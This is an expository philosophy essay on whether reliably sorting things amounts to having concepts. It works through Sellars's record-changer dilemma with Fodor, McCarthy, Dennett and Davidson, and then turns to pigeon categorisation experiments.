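# Does reliable sorting amount to having concepts? Sellars's record-changer dilemma

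## What having a concept means, and why sorting seemed enough

A concept is a component of thought. Someone who thinks that the neighbour's dog is asleep uses a concept of dogs, and uses it again in thinking that dogs descend from wolves. Psychologists appeal to concepts to explain how people categorise, infer, remember and learn. Few philosophers of mind dispute that role, but they disagree about what it takes to have a concept. A simple answer is that a creature has the concept of a dog if it can tell dogs from everything else. But many machines can also tell one sort of thing from another. A record-changer, a phonograph that plays through a stack of discs, can respond differently to discs of different sizes. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used it to challenge the simple answer, since anyone who accepts that answer seems committed to saying that a phonograph has concepts.

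### Three uses of the word

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "concept". *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) opens with the logician Gottlob Frege's complaint that people use the word sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical sense, and sometimes in a confused mixture of the two. *Concepts* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists mental representations, abilities and abstract objects as candidates for what concepts are.

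In cognitive science a concept is usually a mental representation, an item in the mind or brain that stands for something, such as dogs, and combines with other items roughly as words combine in a sentence. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and so comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On the representational theory, her beliefs share parts (symbols for Dave, for Ben, for being taller), and she forms the new belief because of how those parts fit together. The theory also explains how a finite mind can think an unlimited number of thoughts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as the standard view. Daniel Dennett objected that one can sensibly say a chess program thinks it good to get the queen out early, even when nothing in the program has that content.

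Philosophers who distrust inner symbols, such as Michael Dummett, take a concept to be an ability. The concept of a cat, for example, might be the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Dummett argued that an inner image or symbol explains nothing by itself, because we would still have to ask what makes it a symbol for cats, so we might as well explain the outward skill directly. His critics answer that the skill also needs explaining, and that the best explanation will probably involve inner representations.

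A concept can also be an abstract content, the thing that the word "cat" means and that two people can both grasp. A reader can learn something from being told that George Orwell is Eric Blair, but not from being told that George Orwell is George Orwell. Followers of Frege conclude that the two names differ in content even though they refer to the same man. Christopher Peacocke, who individuates concepts in this way, adds that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, which would be odd if concepts were items in people's heads. Those who think concepts are mental representations reply that a type of representation can exist even if no one ever has an instance of it, just as a word can exist even if no one ever says it.

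One can combine these views, since a person might have a representation with abstract content and show it through abilities. A sorting skill is an ability, so on the ability view it could be all or part of the concept. On the other two views, it can only be evidence that the sorter has the right representation or grasps the right content. Concept possession is what matters in each case. It means being able to think of things as Fs, where "F" stands for any class, such as dogs, red things or twelve-inch discs.

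### Discrimination and the sorting view

To discriminate Fs is to respond in one way to Fs and in another way to everything else. A room thermostat does this with cold air. In older thermostats, a strip made of two metals bends as the air cools and, below the set temperature, closes a circuit that switches on the heating. When the room warms up, the strip bends back and the heating goes off. The thermostat does this consistently, and even while the room is warm, the heating would come on if the temperature fell. The philosopher Robert Brandom, Sellars's colleague at Pittsburgh, calls a stable tendency of this sort a reliable differential responsive disposition. Iron has one, since it rusts in damp air and stays bright in dry air. Parrots have them too, and people have a great many. Anyone can apply the definition without first deciding whether the thing thinks.

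According to the sorting view, reliably discriminating Fs is enough for having the concept of an F. A different and weaker claim is that being able to sort Fs is necessary for having the concept. A philosopher can accept the weaker claim while denying the sorting view. Much of the writing that made the sorting view attractive supports only the weaker claim, or doesn't distinguish the two.

Much of the appeal of the sorting view came from empiricists, who derive all concepts from sensory experience. John Locke wrote that the understanding stores up appearances, usually with names attached, as standards "to rank real existences into sorts, as they agree with those patterns". If a concept is a stored pattern, and applying it means checking things against that pattern, then a system that does this matching well would seem to have most of what it needs to have the concept. William James came even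 closer to the sorting view. In a passage reproduced by the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, he allowed that creatures "extremely low in the intellectual scale" may have conception, and that all they need is to recognise the same experience again.

The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price gave recognition its fullest treatment in *Thinking and Experience* (1953). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* explains, he began from the fact that the same kinds of things recur, such as red things, worms and leaves. If everything were always new, nobody could form a concept. He took recognition to be the fundamental intellectual process, and held that a genuine concept must be "cashable", meaning that its owner can recognise instances on meeting them. He thought none of this needs language. A father recognises his son without saying so, and a child could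 not learn words without first recognising a word when it is repeated.

Price requires little of simple recognition, such as identifying a thing as white. Broad (1954), in *Critical Notes*, a review of the book, reports that earlier white things must have left a lasting impression, but the recogniser need not explicitly compare, contrast or abstract. Price even considered an animal that had come into existence one second ago with a full set of apparent memories. If it were a cat, on Price's account it would recognise the look of a mouse, though it had never seen one. Broad thought this close to a tautology, because Price asked nothing more of recognition than a feeling of familiarity. Price also concluded that simple recognition lies below the level at which "true" and "false" apply. That is awkward for anyone who wants to build concepts out of recognition alone, since the thought that something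 is a mouse can be false.

Price did not hold the sorting view. He thought that recognising things in their presence prepares the way for conceptual thinking, the capacity to think of them in their absence. He placed the use of signs between the two. An animal that takes smoke as a sign of fire becomes readier to meet a fire it cannot yet see, and it can misread the sign. A thermostat, by contrast, cannot prepare for a cold night. Price's demand that every concept be cashable looks too strong today, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, because people seem able to think about neutrinos without being able to pick one out.

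Psychologists focused on sorting for a more practical reason. They cannot ask a pigeon or a baby what it is thinking, but they can count how often it responds to one class of pictures and not another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, researchers who say that non-human animals have concepts often mean only that a behavioural response generalises across a category, though some also require processing that goes beyond perception. Researchers studying children's language made a similar assumption. Summarising accounts of word learning in 2000, Paul Bloom wrote that they all take knowing a word's meaning to involve being able to tell what it applies to from what it does not. Sorting is a reasonable test for having a concept, but having the concept need not consist in being able to sort, just as a fever can indicate an infection without being the infection.

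### Fodor's diagnosis

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Jerry Fodor argued that nearly all English-speaking philosophy of mind in the twentieth century had made a single mistake, which he called "concept pragmatism". This is the doctrine that having a concept is a matter of what one knows, and above all of what one knows *how* to do. He attributed it both to W. V. Quine and B. F. Skinner, who hoped to describe the know-how in purely behavioural terms, and to Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson, who did not think that possible. At its simplest, the know-how consists of two skills, sorting and inferring. At a 2005 symposium, transcribed in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, Fodor added that for psychologists the skills were typically sorting skills.

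Fodor's history is polemical, and his charge against Heidegger rests on hearsay. His evidence also doesn't quite show that people held the sorting view as defined above, because Bloom's sentence makes sorting a part of knowing a meaning and leaves open what else might be involved. Still, the assumption that sorting is essential to having a concept was clearly common, and Fodor had arguments against it.

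One argument concerns how concepts combine. Nobody can sort all dogs from all non-dogs, since some dogs died long ago without trace and others live too far away ever to be seen, so the skill can at most cover good examples in favourable conditions. But having two such limited skills does not guarantee having the skill for their combination. Anyone who can think of bluebirds and of things that fly by night can think of a night-flying bluebird. Blue things, however, are easiest to spot in daylight and night-fliers at night, and the best way to detect a night-flying bluebird might be by a song it sings after dark, which neither of the simpler skills would lead one to listen for. If having a concept required such a sorting skill, Fodor argued, it would be a mystery why people who have the simple concepts practically always have the compound one as well.

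His other argument starts from a world in which all dogs bark and nothing else does. A person there who had the concept of a barker, but no concept of a dog, could sort dogs perfectly. Asking what the person would do with a silent dog or a barking seal could help show which concept guides the sorting. No such test works for triangles and closed three-sided figures, because no possible figure is one without being the other. Sorting behaviour alone therefore can't show which of several concepts that apply to the same things the sorter is using. This is called the coextension problem. Fodor concluded that sorting shows someone has a concept only if they sort *according to* that concept. A person can do that only with a concept they already have, so the sorting condition is circular as an account of what having the concept consists in.

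Fodor proposes that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such, and nothing further. A person may think about Granny's favourite animals, which may all be dogs, without thinking of them as dogs, and that would not count as thinking about dogs as such. Fodor called the position Cartesian, and McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, quotes a later statement that extends it to tables, prime numbers and so on "with perfect generality". On this view, sorting is one of many things a person can do *because* they have the concept.

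Fodor told the 2005 symposium that you can think about things you are unable to sort, but cannot sort things you are unable to think about. The first half seems right, since we can think about long-dead dogs but cannot sort them. The second half is false if sorting means discrimination, since a thermostat discriminates temperatures without thinking about them. It is true only if sorting means dividing things by a criterion one has in mind, which already presupposes thought. Fodor gives good reasons for denying that a concept is a sorting skill, but no way of telling which discriminating systems think about what they discriminate. "Being able to think about dogs as such" means almost the same as having the concept, and Fodor admitted that he had not shown his view to be correct. His account does make clear that, if the sorting view were true, a skill at sorting dogs would have to amount to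 being able to think about dogs as such.

### Sellars and the dependence on language

Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) studied in the 1930s at Oxford, where Price was among his influences, and later taught at Iowa, Minnesota, Yale and, from 1963, Pittsburgh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* lists his attack on what he called the "myth of the given" among his chief contributions. He made the attack in the essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). The myth is the idea that some sensory episodes provide knowledge merely by occurring, so that a person who senses a red patch thereby knows that they are sensing something red. Sellars held instead a thesis he called psychological nominalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, this is the view that all awareness is a linguistic affair, because being aware of a patch *as* red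 requires classifying it, and classifying depends on a public language. Sellars accepted that there are sensations but denied that having one is already a way of knowing what sort of thing it is.

*The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory* (Vinci, 2017) examines an argument that rests on three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that sensing something red entails knowing, without inference, that it is red. The second is that nobody has to learn to sense. The third is that people have to learn the ability to know that a thing is such-and-such. Sellars expected empiricists to keep the third claim, which would force them either to give up the idea that sensing is a kind of knowing or to say that people learn to sense.

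Sellars had once been a convinced empiricist about concepts. Such an empiricist thinks that a child first becomes aware of redness and then attaches the word "red" to it. *Hegel on Representation and Thought* (1987) reports that Price called the traditional picture behind this view "inspectivism", because it likens the mind's grasp of a general quality to sight. Sellars proposed to drop the idea of mental sight and describe awareness of a quality in terms of dispositions to use words. Vinci complains, with some justification, that the 1956 essay never quite supplies the argument against wordless awareness of qualities. He reconstructs one, partly from an earlier paper. It holds that a person who reports seeing whiteness in the snow is really reporting that they see *that the snow is white*, and that seeing that something is so is making a move in a language. Vinci concedes that much of the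 reconstruction is speculative.

Many philosophers reject the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who credit animals with concepts usually do so because an internal system of representation best explains a large body of data on animal behaviour, and they see no reason to require speech as well. Fodor would instead object that dispositions to use words are still skills. Sellars thought that discrimination alone was not enough for a concept, and he looked to inference for part of what was missing. On Fodor's view, he had only replaced a simple skill with a complicated one.

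Both complaints bear on the unsettled question of what, if anything, having a concept requires beyond responding reliably. Suppose that a thermostat, a cat and a child all respond reliably to the cold, but only the child can think of the room as cold. Something besides the reliable response must then make the difference, and we must be able to look for it in a system that may or may not have concepts. If we find nothing of the kind, the child's concept may be no more than a reliable response.

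## The record-changer and the dilemma

A record-changer's workings are much easier to trace than what happens in a cat or a child between the cold air and the shiver. We can take off the turntable and follow each movement from the edge of the disc to the needle. If the machine does everything the sorting view requires and still seems to have no concepts, we should be able to see what is missing.

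### How a changer senses the size of a disc

Most records were 7, 10 or 12 inches across. The music begins near the rim, so where the needle has to come down depends on the record's size. A needle that comes down 5 inches from the centre of a 12-inch record misses the opening of the piece. One that comes down 6 inches from the centre of a 10-inch record misses the record and hits the turntable.

Manufacturers dealt with this in different ways. In one simple design, the owner stacks the records on a tall spindle, which holds them above the turntable. When a record ends, its groove runs steeply inwards and carries the pickup arm with it until the arm trips a lever. The lever connects the motor to a set of cams, rotating pieces of metal with uneven edges that push other parts as they turn. One cam lifts the arm and swings it out of the way. Another frees a thin rod, the feeler, which a spring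 pulls towards the spindle until it meets the rim of the lowest record in the stack. A 12-inch record stops the feeler 6 inches from the spindle, a 10-inch record at 5 inches and a 7-inch record at 3½ inches. The far end of the feeler moves a metal block with three steps, and each stopping place brings a different step into the path of the pickup arm. The record then drops, the arm swings back until it hits the step, and the needle comes down at the start of the music.

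So the changer has a reliable differential responsive disposition towards 12-inch records, just as the thermostat has one towards cold air. The whole process consists of pieces of metal pushing one another.

### The argument step by step

In *Language, Rules and Behavior*, an essay for a volume on the philosopher John Dewey, Sellars used a dog to distinguish conforming to a generalisation from acting on a rule. Suppose someone trains a dog to sit up when he snaps his fingers. The dog's behaviour conforms to the generalisation "this animal sits up when my fingers snap", but we would hardly say that the dog acts on a rule of sitting up. Sellars complained that much of what philosophers took for tough-minded psychology just stretched this pattern of snap, sit and sugar to cover all thought. The essay does not mention a record-changer, but if we apply the distinction to one, we get a dilemma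 for anyone who holds the sorting view. The premises below are a reconstruction, not Sellars's own wording.

1. A record-changer reliably discriminates 12-inch records.
2. If reliably discriminating Fs is enough for having the concept of an F, then anything that reliably discriminates Fs has that concept, whether it consists of metal or of flesh.
3. So if the sorting view is true, a record-changer has the concept of a 12-inch record.
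4. If the sorting view is false, a living thing that does the same sorting as the changer (its protoplasmic counterpart) does not have the concept just because it sorts.
5. Adult human beings do have concepts.
6. So if the sorting view is false, something besides reliable sorting separates people from things that merely discriminate, and whoever rejects the view owes an account of what it is.
7. The sorting view is either true or false.
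8. So either record-changers have concepts, or someone still has to explain where conceptual thought begins.

The dilemma is that we must either accept the sorting view, and with it the conclusion that a phonograph has concepts, or reject the view and explain what having concepts requires beyond reliable sorting.

Premise 2 only spells out what "enough" means. If sorting is enough in an animal but not in a machine, because being alive adds something, then sorting is enough only when combined with being alive, and the sorting view is false as it stands. Premise 4 follows in the same way, and hardly anyone will deny premise 5.

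The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which is that the machine does what supporters of the sorting view count as having a concept when a child does it. Without this premise, there would be no reason to think that the sorting view applies to phonographs.

The dilemma refutes the sorting view only if we add the premise that record-changers lack concepts, which the argument itself does not assume. Most people find this premise too obvious to need defending, but some able philosophers and computer scientists do not, for reasons discussed below.

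### Are there only two options?

Premise 7 is a truth of logic, so nobody can escape the dilemma by giving the sorting view a third truth-value. But some positions don't fit neatly under either horn.

One reply is that having a concept is a matter of degree, and that the changer has a tiny amount of what a child has a lot of. Sellars would have had some sympathy with talk of degrees. He wrote that knowing a language is like knowing how to dance or play bridge, and that the duffer knows how to play bridge just as the champion does. But both of them are playing bridge, while the card table isn't playing at all. Someone who thinks that concepts come in degrees must still say what the child has more of. If the answer is that the child sorts more things, or sorts them more finely, this is the sorting view again. Any other answer belongs on the second horn, even if there is no sharp point at which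 concepts begin.

Another response is to distinguish a thin sense of "concept", in which a record-changer has concepts, from a richer sense, in which it does not. Some animal researchers use the word in the thin sense, which is a legitimate choice of terms. But thin concepts do not explain how someone who thinks that the neighbour's dog is asleep can go on to think that dogs descend from wolves. The dilemma returns when we ask about the concepts that do explain this.

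Fodor's position is the most awkward, because he denied that having a concept consists in any skill, whether sorting or something else. He could therefore accept premises 1 to 5 but reject the requirement in premise 6 to explain what separates a thinker from a sorter. This would be logically consistent, since some differences may have no informative analysis. But without such an explanation, we have no basis for deciding whether a new system is a thinker or a sorter.

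Sellars also rejected one traditional explanation of the difference between people and machines, that people apprehend the general quality itself and machines do not. He imagined a person, blind from birth, who gains sight without ever having heard a colour word and then makes up a private language for colours. Many philosophers would picture this person as first apprehending the universals Red and Green and then fitting symbols to them. Sellars allowed this as a metaphor, provided nobody took it to explain how the person learned to use the symbols. Similarly, saying that a record collector grasps twelve-inchness and the changer doesn't only names the difference without explaining it.

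### Which class does the machine pick out?

Premise 1 is less secure than it looks. With a 12-inch disc of stiff cardboard on the spindle, the feeler stops 6 inches from the spindle, the arm swings back to the outermost step, and the needle comes down on cardboard. A metal tray of the right width, or a thumb held in the feeler's way at the right distance, would have the same effect. But the changer will handle a real 12-inch record like a 10-inch one if an inch is missing from its rim where the feeler comes in.

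This is the coextension problem, which Fodor raised with dogs and barkers. In an ordinary living room, people put only undamaged records on the spindle. The 12-inch records, the 12-inch discs and the things that stop the feeler at 6 inches are then the same things, so the machine's behaviour there cannot show which of these classes it is picking out. Experiments with cardboard and thumbs distinguish the classes. They suggest that the machine discriminates whatever stops its feeler at 6 inches, and that premise 1 is false as it stands.

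A supporter of the dilemma can reply that people make errors too. A wax apple fools most of us at a distance, but nobody concludes that we lack the concept of an apple. As Fodor observed, a sorting skill works at most on good examples in favourable conditions. If we judge a child's sorting in favourable conditions, we should judge the machine's in them too, and there it sorts 12-inch records very well. This reply seems fair to me, although somebody has to decide which conditions count as favourable, and for a record-changer that will be the manufacturer or the owner.

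The other possible repair is to change the class. If we say that the machine discriminates things that stop the feeler at 6 inches, premise 1 is true again. But the sorting view then implies that the changer has the concept of a thing that stops the feeler at 6 inches. This is worse for the view than implying that the changer has the concept of a 12-inch record, because anything that can respond at all is a perfect sorter of whatever triggers its response. A doormat, for example, discriminates things heavy enough to dent it. If we always choose the class to fit the response, the sorting view implies that even doormats have concepts that they can never misapply.

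Looking inside the machine doesn't settle which class is the right one either. The rim pushes the feeler, the feeler moves the block, and the block stops the arm. We can call the arm's landing a response to the record, to the position of the feeler or to the position of the block, and each of these is a real cause. If we tell a record collector that the disc on the spindle is cardboard, she will take back "that's a record" but not "that's 12 inches across". She can give up one claim and keep the other because each is connected differently to her other beliefs. The changer, by contrast, has only one response for both being a record and being 12 inches across.

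### What would count as a mistake

People take something back when they find that they were wrong, so the next question is whether the changer can be wrong. When the needle comes down on the cardboard, that is wrong only by the standard of the owner, who hears a scraping noise and may have to buy a new needle. An artist who had swapped the needle for a pen to draw on cardboard discs would be pleased with the same movement, and the feeler, block and cams would be no different.

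Even when a record-changer is broken, we judge it by someone else's standard. Suppose a bent feeler brings the wrong step into place, so that the needle always comes down an inch too far in. We would say that the machine is getting it wrong, but the feeler is bent only by comparison with the shape the manufacturer intended. A fault also can't explain why the other changer lowered its needle onto the cardboard, since that machine was in perfect working order. Nor can we take the machine's usual behaviour as the standard and count the exceptions as mistakes. If the feeler had left the factory bent, the changer would treat every 12-inch record as a 10-inch one and would, by that standard, be right every time.

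Sellars's account of rules helps to explain why these attempts fail. He argued that a moral rule such as "one ought to tell the truth" contains the generalisation that people always say what they believe. That generalisation is false, but this doesn't undermine the rule. A rule that nobody could break could hardly work as a rule. By contrast, a single exception to "This changer lowers its arm at the outer edge for 12-inch records" only makes that statement false. For an exception to be the machine's own mistake, a rule would have to help produce its behaviour. Sellars said that a rule exists as a generalisation in "flesh and blood, or nerve and sinew", one that tends to make itself true by inhibiting whatever would break it.

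Suppose a manufacturer tried to make the changer correct its own mistakes by adding a second feeler, which presses on the disc's surface and lifts the arm again if the surface is soft. This changer would only sort hard discs from soft ones as well as large from small, and it would still fail with the metal tray. An onlooker might say that it had noticed and corrected its mistake, but we call the second movement a correction because we know that the machine is for playing records. I don't think this shows that no machine could correct itself, but it does show that adding another discrimination doesn't obviously add a standard.

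We can't explain the machine's lack of a concept by saying that it has no rule for applying one, such as "when the disc is 12 inches across, respond like this". Only something that could already recognise a disc *as* 12 inches across could use that rule, so the rule can't explain the ability to recognise it. Sellars made the same point about people. Some philosophers of his day thought that words are connected to the world by rules like "when I have such-and-such experiences, I am to say 'I see red'". Sellars pointed out that you must already know when you are seeing red to obey this rule, so it cannot explain how you come to know it. In a note to *Is there a Synthetic a Priori?*, Sellars (1953) added that he had yet to find a "semantical rule" in the literature that was genuinely a rule.

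In Sellars's own account, the connection with the world comes from training. A child learns to respond to the noise "blue" in much the same way as a dog learns to respond to "bone". Sellars called this tied behaviour, because it depends on what is in front of the creature at the time. The child goes beyond the dog when "blue" also gains a place in a system of symbols whose use is subject to rules, and only then is "blue" a word. Discrimination still links thought to its surroundings, but something counts as a thought because of its place in the system. This begins to answer the second horn of the dilemma.

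Sellars himself raised an obvious objection. If rules are made of language, and language needs rules, then we seem to need rules for the rules, and so on without end. He accepted that rules are subject to further rules, but denied that this does any harm, because a person can act on a rule without running the words of the rule through their head each time. That seems right about fluent speakers, but it makes it harder to say how acting on a rule differs from merely conforming to it, when both may look the same from outside and neither has to involve thinking of the rule. Sellars called his remarks about rules metaphorical and unscientific, and said that the psychology which ought to replace them scarcely existed. He did not think this psychology would need any non-natural ingredient, and he expected the laws of animal learning to explain even what mathematicians do.

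In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars wrote as though "classificatory consciousness" were the same as knowing that something is thus and so. Vinci objects that one can judge that something is so without knowing it. The person fooled by the wax apple does not know that it is an apple, but she has classified it as one, and she could not have done that without the concept. The changer's trouble with the cardboard disc therefore goes beyond a lack of knowledge, since it seems not to have made a judgement that could have been false.

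### McCarthy and the beliefs of thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs, although it has only three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He admitted that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose the example because it is simple enough to show what ascribing a belief involves, and partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He proposed that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

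We could use the same method to attribute three beliefs to the record-changer, one for each step on the metal block. This is about the most favorable treatment the first horn could get.

John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, for example that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. Many readers will agree with him about thermostats, but his argument does little more than restate the claim McCarthy had set out to question.

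A better reply uses McCarthy's own test. If I learn that my neighbour believes her room is too cold, I learn that she may put on a jumper, look for an open window or change her mind when she sees the thermometer. If I learn that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, I learn that a circuit is closed. McCarthy could say that the two pieces of information overlap, since both my neighbour and the thermostat are likely to bring about some heating, but they are not the same. In another note to the 1953 paper, Sellars observed that a statement about what a word means can convey information about someone's habits without being a description of those habits. Similarly, "It thinks the room is cold" may give a repairman useful information about the circuit without being a true report of a thought.

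Even if the changer had McCarthy's three beliefs, it is not clear that it would have any concepts. McCarthy matched whole sentences to whole states of the machine, but a concept is a part that different thoughts can share. When the feeler moves from 6 inches to 5, the changer goes from "this disc is 12 inches across" to "this disc is 10 inches across". The two states share no part that stands for the disc, whereas several of Sue's beliefs about who is taller share the symbol for Dave.

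### Dennett and the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett defended a more careful position in *True Believers* (1981). He argued that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking what he called the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, there is no further fact about whether the system really believes anything.

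This does not justify attributing beliefs to everything. Dennett pointed out that one could describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. We could then predict that it will stay put, but we learn nothing new from this description. Such a description is slightly more useful for the changer. If we suppose that it wants to play every record from the beginning and believes that this one is 12 inches across, we can predict where the needle will come down. But to predict what it will do with a tray, a thumb or a chipped record, we have to look at the feeler. Once we have done that, we can make all these predictions from the feeler alone, including where the needle will come down.

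Dennett also addressed coextension. Nothing inside a simple thermostat ties it to the temperature of a room, because the same switch could regulate something else if it were connected to different equipment. As we give a system more senses and more ways of acting, fewer interpretations fit it. On this view, adding many connected abilities, such as feeling for grooves and listening for music, would make it more definite that the changer is detecting records. Some room for reinterpretation would always remain, but eventually nobody would find the alternatives worth considering.

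Dennett's sharpest challenge, in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), concerns mistakes. He described a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. It also accepts metal slugs of the same size and weight, and we call this an error. If its owners move it to Panama and use it to accept a local coin that it cannot tell from a quarter, accepting a quarter becomes the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. This agrees with what I said about the artist with the cardboard discs, but Dennett went on to claim that people are in the same position. He argued that our internal states also mean what they do because of the jobs they do, and that these jobs come from natural selection instead of an owner.

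If that is right, it was unfair to ask for a mistake by the machine *itself*, because people don't make mistakes in that sense either. Dennett's critics, including Searle and Fodor, reply that a person's thoughts have their meaning whether or not anybody interprets them or finds a use for them. I do not know how to settle this dispute, but the sorting view would not follow even if Dennett were right. He requires a believer to show a large and varied pattern of behaviour that makes sense in the light of beliefs and desires, and reliably sorting one class of things from another falls far short of that. His account gives us reason to think that a machine could have concepts, but also to doubt that the record-changer has any to speak of.

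### Butterflies and olive trees

Donald Davidson made a very similar argument without using a machine. If being able to tell red from green, or moist from dry, were enough for having a concept, we would have to say that butterflies and olive trees have concepts. Davidson thought we should not say this, even if the creature had learned to discriminate. In his view, having a concept means classifying things while understanding that one may have misclassified something.

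If the record-changer were our only example, we might suppose that it lacks concepts because it is a machine, and that the same sorting would be enough in anything alive. Davidson's olive tree counts against this. It is alive, and its roots respond differently to wet and dry soil, yet hardly anyone thinks it has the concept of moisture. His butterfly is a less useful example because it has a nervous system, and someone inclined to credit animals with concepts may think the butterfly has them too, whereas a record-changer has no inner life to wonder about.

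Sellars's argument also differs in structure from Davidson's. Davidson thought it absurd that olive trees could have concepts, and concluded that the sorting view is false. Sellars's dilemma does not depend on that absurdity, because it is also a problem for anyone who rejects the sorting view. Davidson did go on to say what else is needed, but his account is demanding. It requires me to understand that I may have misclassified something. That seems to require the idea of being wrong, which is a sophisticated idea to demand of anyone who wants to think about water. The requirement does fit the trouble with the cardboard disc very well. A looser version might require only that a creature be able to correct a mistake, without having to think of it as a mistake.

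Others have looked for an account that depends less on language or reflection. In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson draws on Sellars to develop a test that could be given to animals. Nelson proposes that tasks require concepts if they call for awareness of an abstract relation, and that other tasks need only what Sellars called picturing, a structural and causal correspondence between a system's states and its surroundings. Nelson's example of a task that requires concepts is relational matching-to-sample, in which an animal sees a pair of things, such as two identical shapes, and has to choose another pair that is alike in the same way, even though the things in it are new.

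An ordinary changer would fail, since it responds to one disc at a time. But a manufacturer could give it two feelers joined by a bar that lies level only when two discs have the same radius. That machine would sort pairs into "same" and "different" with no more thought than the original needed to sort discs, but it could not match two colours or two tunes. Success at such a task is therefore a sign of concepts only if the animal can also apply the relation to things that neither evolution nor training has specially equipped it to compare.

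## Pigeons and other living sorters

Pigeons can learn to sort things that nothing in their evolution prepared them for, such as Impressionist paintings and slides of breast tissue. They therefore give the best support to a common reply to Sellars, that a machine that sorts has no concepts but an animal that sorts does. This reply gives up the claim that sorting alone is enough for having concepts, but it would be an easy way to deal with the second horn. If the record-changer lacks concepts because it isn't alive, we can say where conceptual thought begins without a theory of language or inference.

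Whether this reply works depends partly on how animals sort. If they sort in a way that no simple mechanism could match, the sorting itself might be a sign of concepts. Otherwise, its supporters must find something else in the animal that turns sorting into thought.

### People, trees and paintings

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons photographs from a stock of more than 1,200 slides. About half the pictures in a session had people in them, at various distances and often partly hidden behind a tree or a car. A hungry pigeon got food only for pecking at pictures with people in them. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later reported that the birds learned this quickly and also responded differently to the two sorts of picture on first seeing them. Other experimenters confirmed the result and found that pigeons could tell apart two pictures identical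 except for a human figure. So the birds were not just responding to the kinds of place where people photograph one another.

Herrnstein and colleagues later got similar results with trees, water and one particular person. The pictures without trees included near misses, such as a stick of celery and a vine climbing a wall. The experimenters could find no simple visual element common to all the tree pictures. In this respect a pigeon is very different from a record-changer, which responds to a single distance.

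Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that their birds learned so easily because they already had the concept of a person and only needed to apply it to photographs. Dittrich and Adam (2010) point out that we can't assume birds see photographs as we do, since the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived some 310 million years ago. A pigeon might be sorting coloured patterns without connecting them to the people who feed it.

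Shigeru Watanabe and colleagues (1995) trained pigeons to distinguish Monet's paintings from Picasso's. The birds could then sort new paintings by the two artists. They also tended to treat Cézanne and Renoir like Monet, and Braque and Matisse like Picasso. Turning the paintings upside down disrupted the sorting of Monets but not of Picassos, perhaps because the birds had used the recognisable objects in the Monets.

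The results are easiest to interpret for breast cancer. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) put hungry pigeons in a box with a touchscreen. Each bird pecked a few times at a magnified picture of breast tissue, then chose between a blue and a yellow button, one for benign tissue and the other for malignant. A right choice brought a food pellet, and a wrong one brought the same picture back until the bird got it right. Each bird started with 24 pictures and did 144 trials a day. In 15 days, accuracy rose from 50 per cent, which is chance, to about 85 per cent. The experimenters then mixed in 24 new pictures. On the first day, the birds correctly classified 87 per cent of the familiar pictures and 85 per cent of the new ones.

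The malignant samples tended to be darker, so four other pigeons saw versions in a single purplish hue with the brightness evened out. They learned to sort these too, but did worse with new pictures than the birds trained in colour. The experimenters also scored each picture by how many of the four birds had called it malignant. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen malignant picture would score higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. This ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 for individual birds and was 0.99 for the four together.

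The pigeons did much worse with mammograms of breast masses, which even radiologists find difficult to classify. After 80 days of training, two birds were about 80 per cent accurate and the other two about 60. With new pictures, they averaged 50 per cent on the first day and 44 per cent over the next four. Levenson and colleagues concluded that the birds had memorised the training pictures, which is plausible, since pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images. Anyone who watched only the training sessions would have said that the two better birds could tell malignant masses from benign ones.

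### Same and different

The members of these classes have something visual in common, even if it is hard to say what. But one pair of matching things need not look like another. For example, two identical photographs of a flower look nothing like two identical photographs of a lorry.

Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright (2006) showed pigeons one picture above another. After pecking the upper picture, a bird had to peck the lower one if the two were the same, or a white rectangle if they were different. Pigeons trained with only eight pictures got 51.3 per cent right with new ones, close to chance. As the experimenters enlarged the training set to 1,024 pictures, accuracy with new pictures rose to 84.6 per cent, as good as with familiar ones. Longer training alone did not produce this improvement in control groups. Monkeys could learn the same task from fewer examples.

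Pepperberg (1987) gave a grey parrot, Alex, a harder task. She showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?", and he had to answer with his word for colour, shape or material. He did much better than the one in three expected from guessing, including with objects new to him. The right answer for a pair depended on the question, so he could not have succeeded just by attaching a word to each pair.

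This comes close to the test Nelson proposed, in which an animal has to apply a relation to new things. But pigeons are surprisingly bad with some relations that seem obvious to us. In one experiment they spent 49 sessions on 80 drawings, each showing a dot and a closed curve, without learning to sort them by whether the dot was inside the curve. They had some success with new drawings only after the experimenters coloured the insides of the curves bright red and then gradually darkened the red until it matched the background.

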